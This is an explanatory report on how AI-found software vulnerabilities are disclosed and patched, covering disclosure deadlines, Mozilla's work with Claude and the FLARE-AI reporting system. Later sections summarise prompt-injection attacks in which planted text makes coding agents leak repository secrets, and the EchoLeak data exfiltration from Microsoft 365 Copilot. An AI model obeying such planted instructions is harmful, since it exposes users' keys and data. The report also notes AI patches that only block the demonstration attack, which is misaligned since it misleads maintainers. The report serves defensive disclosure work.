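In other cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found several such cases in June 2026, when the dashboard was about three weeks old. It compares them to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic now defines a patched finding as one whose patch arrived after the report, so a flaw like that could be fixed without being counted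 among the 629.

The low figure is only partly due to recent reports. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, about 6%. The 90-day windows for those reports had closed by 20 August, apart from any extensions. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 reports, only 39% of the reports would have had a known patch after more than five months. Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals, so the actual maximum may be somewhat higher.

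The rise from 6% to 12% also doesn't show that maintainers became faster, because the reports counted in November were a different mixture and went to different people. The number of projects grew from 281 to 680, and the share of reports that skipped outside review fell from 71% to 63%. Anthropic also prioritises severe flaws and considers how busy a project is before sending it more reports.

A better way to measure repair would be to take all the reports Anthropic sent in one month and count how many the maintainers had fixed, rejected, identified as duplicates or left open after six months. That would separate slow repair from reports that never needed a patch.

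In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could look for flaws in their own software. The low number has ordinary explanations, but Schneier is right that outsiders had to take much of the data on trust. The hashes only partly solve this, because nobody can check a finding against its hash until Anthropic publishes the finding.

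### Where the findings wait

Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it reports. By November, at least 28,000 candidate flaws had not gone to an outside firm or a maintainer. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. Since then, the number of candidates has risen by about 15,000 and the number of reports by only 3,500.

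If Anthropic hired more reviewers, maintainers would receive reports even faster. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 149 a week, while its count of known patches grew by only 23. The number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports don't need a patch, but repairs would still have to be several times faster to keep up with new reports.

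In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Its policy is to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

This is considerate to maintainers, but it only moves the queue from their inboxes to Anthropic's list. The disclosure window doesn't start until Anthropic sends the report, so a flaw can wait for months with no deadline while the people who could fix it don't know it exists.

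### How Mozilla came to accept findings in bulk

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Anthropic for more reports (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The Anthropic researchers had been testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. They worried that some of these were in the model's training data, so they asked it to find new ones in the current version.

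Claude reported its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. It was a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may let an attacker put harmful data there. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw and filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a proposed patch. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

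A Mozilla researcher then contacted Anthropic. After a technical discussion and a few more confirmed reports, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, without checking each crash or being sure it mattered for security. Anthropic sent 112 reports, which revealed 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity and fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148.

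About one report in five therefore identified a vulnerability. That isn't far above the share in curl's batch, but Mozilla had invited the reports and had engineers to handle them. It could also sort them easily. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the Firefox team said that a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch were key to trusting the reports. A test case that crashes the browser takes little effort to run, and Mozilla's engineers know the code, so they can then judge more quickly than an outsider whether the crash is dangerous.

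The order of events probably mattered too. Mozilla accepted unchecked reports only after Anthropic had sent a few that its own staff had checked. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), just a few months earlier open-source projects had mostly known AI-generated reports as slop. If Anthropic had started with fifty unchecked crashes, Mozilla would have had little reason to treat them differently.

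Mozilla later ran the search itself. According to a summary on daily.dev, it built a system that writes and runs test cases to confirm bugs and discard false alarms, and connected it to the rest of the process, from removing duplicates to releasing the fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April 2026 releases, including 271 found with Mythos Preview, 180 of which it rated as high severity.

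In one month, Mozilla alone fixed two-thirds as many security bugs as Anthropic's dashboard shows across 680 projects. Mozilla has paid engineers, its own test machines and a regular release schedule, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. The model can find flaws in both kinds of project, but only those with staff like Mozilla's can fix hundreds at once.

### How long the senders wait

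OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find many more vulnerabilities, but they set opposite rules for publishing them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure timelines open-ended by default. The company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. It may still publish a flaw if it decides that publication is in the public interest.

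Anthropic originally gave maintainers 90 days. For vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027, it will cut this to 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, is also shortening its deadlines.

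| Sender and period | Publication if there is no fix | Full details if there is a fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy of June 2025 | No set date | No set date |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days after the report | 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 or 45 days after the report | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days after the report | 30 days after the patch |
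| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days after the report | 90 days after the report |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days after the report | 60 days after the report |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days after the report | 30 days after the report |

Under Google Project Zero's new rule, the details of a flaw come out on day 90 whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Under the old rule, a patch on day 83 meant that the details came out on day 113, which gave users a month to install it. If the patch comes early, the new rule can delay publication. In Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, but under the new rule the details stay private until day 90.

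Under Anthropic's new rule, the timing of disclosure still depends on the patch. If a maintainer fixes a serious flaw on day 29, Anthropic will normally hold back the full technical details until day 59. If the fix is due on day 31, Anthropic may publish on day 30, before users are protected. The maintainer can ask for 14 more days, so a short delay need not lead to publication before the fix.

The policy is less clear about what Anthropic publishes when a patch comes out. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to share details when the deadline passes or the patch appears, whichever is sooner, but also states that full technical details normally wait 30 days after the patch. Garrity criticised the same two statements in the older version as contradictory. Anthropic may mean to publish a short description first and instructions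 for reproducing the flaw later, which would reconcile them, but it would help if the policy said so.

Anthropic hasn't always kept to its deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that had passed the 90-day limit and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November the company still hadn't published some overdue reports of serious flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the maintainers of the affected projects another 30 days, after which it will publish. The delay may have protected users, but maintainers will take a 30-day deadline less seriously if the 90-day one had no consequences.

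### The argument from rediscovery

Anthropic and Project Zero both justify shorter disclosure windows by the growing risk that someone else will find the same flaw before it is made public. This risk existed before AI tools. Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* cites a study of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, in which 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android vulnerabilities, the figure was 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

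If other people find a flaw at a constant average rate λ, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The Android figure of 20% within 90 days gives a λ of about 0.0025 a day. At that rate, the chance within 60 days is 14%, which matches the study. The last column of the table shows the chances if AI tools made rediscovery ten times faster, a number chosen only for illustration.

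| Days since the report | At the older Android rate | At ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 52% |
| 60 | 14% | 77% |
| 90 | 20% | 89% |

At the older rate, probably nobody else will find a flaw while it is kept private for 90 days, but at the faster rate somebody else probably will within a month. Some of those who find it are honest researchers, but each additional person who knows about it makes a leak or an attack more likely.

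Nobody has published a good estimate of the current rate of rediscovery. Anthropic says only that it is seeing more of it. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but this overstates the change for a typical flaw, because people are sending more reports overall and many of them look for the same easy targets.

Two cases show how quickly secrecy about a flaw can fail. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let people buy from an online shop for nothing. When the researcher Himanshu Anand reported it, he learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The article also describes Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw for which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo. Other people had found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch ready.

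A second argument for shorter windows is that attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new code. Anand used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in 30 minutes. Project Zero sees little value in keeping the details secret for another month after the patch, since a capable attacker can already work them out.

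These arguments are convincing for flaws that maintainers can fix quickly, but weaker for flaws that take longer, because publication raises the chance that attackers know about a flaw to nearly 100%. In the illustration above, an unfixed flaw published on day 30 had a 48% chance of still being secret. A shorter deadline reduces the total danger only if the benefit of faster fixes outweighs the harm of publishing flaws that are still unfixed.

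### Whether deadlines speed up repair

Deadlines have worked well for Project Zero. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another released security updates twice as often. In a July 2025 update, the team calculated that vendors had met the deadline for a fix in 95.5% of its 2,131 reports to date.

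OpenAI's open-ended policy risks bringing back the delays that Project Zero saw without deadlines. But Project Zero's success doesn't show that deadlines would raise Anthropic's 12% to anywhere close to 95%. Anthropic reported more than twice as many flaws in about a year as Project Zero did in eleven years. Many of Project Zero's reports also went to companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which could move engineers from other work when a deadline approached, but a deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix flaws.

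Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws also depends on few being published. In 2019 the team argued that a handful of such publications helps attackers little, partly because turning a report into a reliable attack takes skill and effort. AI tools are now reducing that effort, as Project Zero itself argues in explaining the shorter deadlines. The 2019 defence would not hold if Anthropic enforced its deadlines on thousands of unfixed flaws, because many more would be published and each would take less effort to exploit.

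The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that under this pressure maintainers will "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replies that volunteer projects fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for a small number of well-prepared reports, but weaker evidence for a project that receives dozens. The curl security team had to stop accepting reports for a month to recover.

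Vendors that Project Zero consulted also said a strict deadline could make them fix its bugs first, even when other people had reported worse ones. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and has thirty waiting, ten of them with a 30-day deadline. It will probably start with those ten, even if others are more dangerous. If every sender sets a 30-day deadline, the project will miss most of the deadlines.

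Anthropic partly avoids this by allowing more time for less severe flaws. Project Zero rejects that approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports its argument that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a maintainer with limited time should consider both the harm and the likelihood of discovery. The disagreement matters more for Anthropic, whose published findings range from low to critical severity, than for Project Zero, which tries to report only serious flaws.

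Using severity also has a drawback. Anthropic normally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days. Some of these lower ratings will be right because, according to Garrity, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude rated flaws more severely than outside reviewers did.

### The exceptions to the deadlines

Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. It allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Project Zero may give extra time for hardware flaws, as it did for the processor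 design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

One exception to Anthropic's new deadlines is for AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from the scanning service that curl used. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to these findings instead. On the November dashboard, 63% of reports had gone out without outside review. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of those, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. If they checked few, most of its reports could be exempt from the new deadlines.

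Exempting unchecked findings from a deadline is reasonable, because maintainers shouldn't have to rush to investigate something that may be wrong. But attackers can rediscover an unchecked flaw as easily as a checked one. Anthropic could count the deadline from the day a person, at Anthropic or at the project, confirms the finding.

### Whether AI can write the patches

Anthropic's case for shorter deadlines also depends on AI making repair faster. Anthropic sends a proposed patch with its reports where it can, but these patches save maintainers time only if enough of them are correct. Suppose a maintainer takes *w* hours to write a patch and *r* hours to review a proposed one, and a proposed patch is correct with probability *p*. Using proposals then takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*w* hours on average, which is less than *w* only when *p* is greater than *r*/*w*. If review takes a third as long as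 writing, more than a third of the proposed patches must be correct for the maintainer to save time.

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26% of AI-written patches fixed the vulnerability without creating a new security problem or wrongly changing how the program behaved. 1Password, which makes a password manager, gave the models starting information that was partly wrong, as a real bug report may be. noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the breakdown for 6,080 patches written by ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

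| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without changing other behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Failed or introduced a new vulnerability | 53.9% |

At 26%, the maintainer in the example above would lose time by relying on the patches. But the test covered only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password chose complex, recent ones. Results varied widely between them, so the average isn't reliable for other flaws, despite the thousands of patches. A simple missing length check, for example, should be easier to fix. Even a wrong patch can help the maintainer find the right part of the code.

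More worryingly, over a third of the successful patches blocked the demonstration attack without fixing the underlying cause. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend that before an AI agent proposes a patch, it check that the original attack no longer works and that the program still passes its tests. A patch that only blocks the demonstration could pass both checks and still leave the program open to a slightly different attack. They recognise that passing these checks isn't enough, and tell maintainers to review such patches as carefully as any other contribution.

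Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes the same problem. The team examined patches by hand and found some that passed every automated check but didn't correctly fix the flaw. In the 2025 study it used as a baseline, an older Claude model correctly fixed 33 of 63 vulnerabilities. The team reports steady progress since then. AI-written patches may therefore save maintainers a lot of work on routine flaws, but someone who understands the code still has to approve each one, and the people who can do that already have too much to do.

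Organisations that use the affected software also face a growing amount of work, since they have to find out which vulnerabilities concern them and install the fixes. ITPro cites a VulnCheck analysis that puts the number of vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 at 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025.

### What carries over to an AI developer's own products

A company that runs its own chatbot avoids many of these delays because it doesn't have to find a maintainer or persuade one to help, and it can assign more engineers to repairs. OpenAI cut off the route from its help forum in about 14 hours and fixed the shared-link flaw in eight days. The 12% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of reports about ChatGPT or Claude that lead to a repair.

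Developers can be slow even when they control the fix, though. Anthropic was still working on the upload route in Claude nearly five months after Rehberger reported it, while it gives others 30 days to fix serious flaws.

The case for shorter disclosure windows applies only partly to hosted products. Attackers can't compare versions of code that stays on a company's servers, so a server fix doesn't reveal the flaw the way a public patch does. They also can't scan private source code with a model, which should slow rediscovery. But anyone can test a public chatbot, and several people may try the same prompt injection within days. Software that customers install, such as Claude Code, is closer to the open-source case because attackers can study each update.

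Project Zero's policy of publishing on a set date, whether or not a flaw has been fixed, could be useful for flaws in a model's behaviour. The team had often argued with vendors about whether a repair was complete, and that question is harder to settle when new training makes an attack rarer without ending it. With a set date, the researcher and the company don't have to agree on whether that counts as a fix. The researcher can publish what the company has changed and how often the attack still works, and leave out the exact text of the attack if it is still dangerous.

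AI developers could also use Anthropic's hashing method for flaws in their own products. When a company rejects a report because its staff had already found the problem, the researcher usually has to take the company's word for it, as Ayush Paul did. If the company had published a hash of its internal finding before the report arrived, it could release the matching document after the fix and prove the claim.

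## Flaws shared by several companies' products, and how the public learns of them

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan reported the same kind of attack to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three paid him, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. He had to prove the flaw to each company separately, and one rejected his report at first. FLARE-AI, the proposed shared reporting system, would let a researcher send one report to every company concerned. Each company would still decide what to tell its customers.

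### One attack on three coding agents

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack on AI agents that help run software projects on GitHub. A project can have an agent review every proposed change or sort every bug report, and strangers can often submit both. The agent reads this text while it has access to the project's API keys and other secrets, so instructions planted in the text could make it reveal those secrets on GitHub itself.

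Guan first found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research, which also covered Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The dates in the table come from a timeline in BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a repost of Guan's findings.

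| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan's report | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| First response | Accepted | Accepted | Closed, later reopened |
| Reward | $100 on 25 November | $1,337 on 20 January | $500 on 4 March |
| Advisory or CVE by 15 April 2026 | None | None | None |

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid the smallest reward. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked the command he had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objects that another command gives the same result, and recommends letting an agent run only a short list of approved commands instead of blocking specific ones.

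GitHub closed the report as a known issue that its staff couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak, and GitHub reopened the case. The timeline records a fix on the day GitHub paid him. But in its closing message, GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was still "exploring ways to further restrict this", so it is unclear how much it had fixed.

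GitHub received its report 114 days after Anthropic did. Anthropic's fix was out for the last 75 of those days, and anyone who read the changed code could have tried the same attack on other agents. Anthropic asks researchers to report shared flaws to each affected company themselves. This takes a lot of unpaid work, because a researcher has to set up and attack each product to find out whether it has the flaw.

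### Shared causes and disputed responsibility

Elad Meged of the security firm Novee has since found related flaws in the same companies' tools. He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their default or recommended configurations. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he traces the flaws to the harness, the software that turns a model's output into commands and decides which ones to allow. One part of the harness approves a step as safe, and a later part relies on that approval without checking whether it still holds. For example, reading a file may be harmless until another part publishes what the agent read.

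Anthropic paid Meged for several rounds of findings. Each patch fixed the flaw he had reported, but he also learned from it where to look next. He thinks paying for one bypass at a time leads a company to treat each as settled without changing the design that allows them. Meged's firm sells this kind of testing, so he has an interest in finding more work. But he found the same pattern at three companies, which supports his view that they need to discuss the problem with each other.

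Sending a report to every affected company doesn't settle which of them should act on it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes another attack on coding agents, which its discoverers reported to Google, GitHub and the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Cline. The paper reproduces two of the replies. Google filed a bug and let its product team decide whether to fix it. GitHub declared the report out of scope because the weakness lay in agents that trust material from an attacker's repository, and GitHub's website was working as intended.

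GitHub's answer is reasonable, since the attacker doesn't bypass any of the site's controls. The agents' makers are better placed to check what their agents trust. But if each of them also decides that someone else should fix the problem, users stay exposed even though every company involved has read the report.

### What 12 reporting systems ask for

FLARE-AI is meant to reduce the work of reporting a flaw to several organisations. Its designers, Longpre and colleagues, first compared 12 reporting systems: four run by AI developers, three by security bodies such as CERT/CC, and five by incident databases and other organisations. The table shows their findings for five of these systems, with FLARE-AI for comparison. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

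| System | Required fields | Total fields | Allows anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 | Yes |

The OpenAI and MITRE forms differ somewhat less than their field counts suggest. OpenAI's seven fields collect 11 kinds of information, and MITRE's 53 collect 19. Still, a researcher reporting the same flaw to both has to fill in two quite different forms.

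Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, including Anthropic's form and the AI Incident Database. The researchers looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025, before the company replaced its unpaid programme with a public bounty, so the number may now be two.

Eight systems, including those of Anthropic and Google, have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A company gains little by warning a rival, and doing so would reveal a weakness in its own product.

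Most forms also lack a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this information critical. Only CERT/CC and Google include one. Analysts need the publication date to decide which flaw to handle first, because one that will be public tomorrow may need attention before a more severe one that nobody else knows about.

Many AI researchers didn't know that developers had channels for reporting flaws. Some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and people who can't work out which to use sometimes post jailbreaks on social media instead.

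### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI grew out of the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, in which Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued for stronger ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. FLARE-AI's designers took from it the principle of accepting every kind of flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved or anyone has been harmed. They then built a form, a common report format and a way to deliver the reports.

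Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations were consulted on the reporting form between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and three for bounty platforms. Security researchers also tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on.

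Suppose a researcher finds that one planted email makes two companies' assistants leak data. FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the normal process stops and the reporter goes to specialised authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The answers to the first two questions determine which of four types the report is: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The researcher answers no to the first and yes to the second, so hers would be a vulnerability report. If a chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose that nobody had yet taken, both answers would be no and the report would describe a hazard.

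The form then shows only the questions that fit the case. It includes questions about the attacker's methods for the leaking assistants, but would omit them for the dangerous dose. Once the researcher selects the two products, the form shows her the companies' usage policies, so she can say which rules the behaviour may break. It also lists suggested recipients for the report.

The designers changed some of the questions in response to the experts' comments. The form originally had one scale for the severity of harm, but academics pointed out that some problems, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, are minor for one person but serious across millions. Reporters now rate harm to individuals and harm across society separately. The designers also changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the reporter was admitting to breaking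 the rules.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a structured file with a standard label for each piece of information. A recipient's software can read the affected model, the severity and the planned publication date without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and several databases use. The researcher can download the file and send it herself, or choose from dozens of recipients and have FLARE-AI deliver it.

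FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports by default, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. But its technical appendix describes functions that let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk. Those functions would need reports to be stored somewhere, and Longpre and colleagues don't explain how that fits with the default of not keeping them.

Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak rises from 2% with one recipient to 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The design reduces this risk by giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. A researcher can reduce it further by sending the report only to those who could help fix the flaw.

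### Whether shared reports would lengthen the queue

If a report takes *t* hours to check and goes to *k* companies, they spend *kt* hours on it in total. If a share *a* of those companies have the flaw, that is *kt*/*ka*, or *t*/*a*, hours for each affected product. The number of recipients cancels out, so sending a report to many companies isn't wasteful in itself, provided that most of them have the flaw.

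If a report takes four hours to check and goes to five companies, they spend 20 hours checking it in total. If all five have the flaw, that is four hours for each affected product, the same as if the researcher had written five separate reports. If only one has it, the companies spend 20 hours of checking for one affected product. If the flaw is invented, the companies waste all 20 hours, and sending the report to five companies takes the sender no more effort than sending it to one.

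Longpre and colleagues expect better information to make each report quicker to check. They also designed FLARE-AI to send each report to the right team, such as security or privacy, which would avoid some of the misrouting Rehberger encountered at Anthropic. They haven't measured either effect, and they leave FLARE-AI's effect on triage speed to future research.

Security researchers consulted for the FLARE-AI paper warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning even if the wording differs. The paper doesn't list duplicate detection among its major design changes. It would be hard to add, because FLARE-AI can't compare a new report with old ones if it doesn't keep them. Recipients would have to detect duplicates themselves, though a common format should make this easier.

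FLARE-AI's consultation ended in August 2025, before automated reports overwhelmed curl and Google's open-source bounty. FLARE-AI therefore requires less of reporters than some recipients now do. It treats contact details and reproduction steps as optional, while Anthropic requires a working demonstration. Reports sent by email may also bypass HackerOne's checks on a researcher's identity and record. Developers that join FLARE-AI would probably want to apply their existing limits to its reports too.

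Companies could save time if they shared their verdicts as well as the reports. If the first company spends four hours reproducing a flaw and tells the other four exactly how, each of them might need only half an hour to test its own product. The total for all five would fall from 20 hours to six. FLARE-AI's design includes status updates that could carry such verdicts, but companies would have to be willing to share them.

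FLARE-AI still appears to be a prototype. Its designers presented it with a public demo at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and several organisations had committed to receive reports from it. They gave no figures for reports delivered or flaws fixed. Their work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should help, but they acknowledge that smaller developers may lack the resources to connect their systems to it.

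With FLARE-AI's shared form, Guan could have alerted GitHub in October, as soon as he suspected that its agent had the same flaw. But GitHub closed the report he later sent, and he got that decision reversed only by studying Copilot's code, which a shared form can't replace.

### EchoLeak and other flaws in hosted products

After fixing a flaw, a company has to decide whether to tell the public. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install.

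EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted Microsoft product, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents, leak that data without the user doing anything. Its severity score of 9.3 is rated critical, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

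Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the flaw. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company had a patch ready by April, but its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft had first tried to block the routes the attack used, which failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were too many other routes. Aim's technology chief said the delay was on the "very high side".

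Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June, after it had already fixed the flaw on its servers. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. The public CVE record, as copied in the vulnerability database GCVE, lists the affected version as a dash, so an administrator can learn from it that the flaw existed but not when her company was exposed.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, handled Guan's report differently. Copilot Agent also runs on the company's servers and also leaked secrets, but its flaw got neither a CVE nor an advisory. Another Copilot flaw, which involved a settings file on the user's own computer, did get an identifier, CVE-2025-53773. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists it among a month of prompt injections. This flaw fits the usual distinction between hosted and installed software, but EchoLeak doesn't.

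GitHub may have seen no reason to publish an advisory because it considered the leak a known limitation of its design. That is a weak reason not to publish one, since the project owners who trusted Copilot with their keys may not have known about the limitation.

The silence of Anthropic and Google is harder to defend. A project adds their tools to its own repository and can keep using an old version after a newer one appears. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Guan as saying he knows that some users were still on a vulnerable version. Those users could have updated, but nobody had told them to. Google later published an advisory for one of Meged's findings in Gemini CLI, with the maximum severity score of 10.

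A correction to an official example may also not reach everyone who has used it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports a prompt injection vulnerability in a sample workflow that Google offers for Gemini CLI. Google corrected the sample and updated its security guidance, but anyone who had copied the old version into a project still has to correct the copy.

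Identifiers for AI flaws are also hard to count. Longpre and colleagues write that only two CVEs related to machine learning exist, one from 2020 and one from 2023. They must be using a narrow definition, because their count leaves out EchoLeak and the other Copilot flaw.

### Whether to publish when users have nothing to install

A company has good reasons to say nothing after it repairs its own server. Customers can't speed up the repair, and security teams that already have thousands of advisories to read would have to spend time on one that requires no action. Publishing the details may also help attackers find the same weakness in another company's product.

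Customers may have work to do even when they have no patch to install. An attacker who has copied an API key can keep using it after the agent is repaired, until the owner replaces the key. Guan suggests that Copilot users check issues they have already assigned to the agent for hidden text, which they can do only if they know about the flaw.

Companies that have lost data may also need to find out what an attacker took. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, but customers had to rely on Microsoft's own investigation. A customer that knows when a flaw was open can at least check its own records for signs of an attack and decide how much data to give the assistant in future.

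Publishing an account of a flaw also helps other developers. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products. The security executive Ensar Seker told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it could affect any assistant that looks up internal documents while also reading untrusted material. A developer who reads about Microsoft's failed first repair can avoid spending months on the same one. Attackers can read the account too, but most of the idea was already known from the dozen earlier cases.

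These benefits justify an advisory when a flaw could have exposed a customer's data or secrets, or when other companies' products probably have it, but not for every small repair to a server. For a hosted product, the advisory should give the dates of exposure, the data at risk and anything customers need to check or replace. A CVE identifier helps connect different accounts of the same flaw, but the dash in EchoLeak's record gives customers none of that information.

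Disclosure is harder to time when several companies share a flaw. If each of three companies has an independent 80% chance of finishing its repair within the disclosure window, the chance that all three finish is 51% (0.8³). With five companies it is 33%. Waiting for the slowest company leaves the others' customers uninformed, but publishing before it finishes exposes its own customers to attack.

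Guan waited to publish until 15 April 2026, six weeks after GitHub resolved his report and 141 days after Anthropic's fix. The delay protected Copilot's users from copycat attacks, but people with an old version of Anthropic's tool went almost five months without a warning. Anthropic could have told them in November to update and replace their keys without describing the attack, and Guan could still have kept the details private until GitHub had responded.

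## Legal protection for researchers and legal duties to report

A researcher who tests several companies' products needs permission from each of them, because entering a computer without authorisation can be a crime and breaking a service's terms can get her account closed. Companies usually give this permission through a promise called a safe harbour. The promises at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ, and none of them binds a prosecutor or another company. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has also required the makers of many software products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

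### How honest research can break a service's terms

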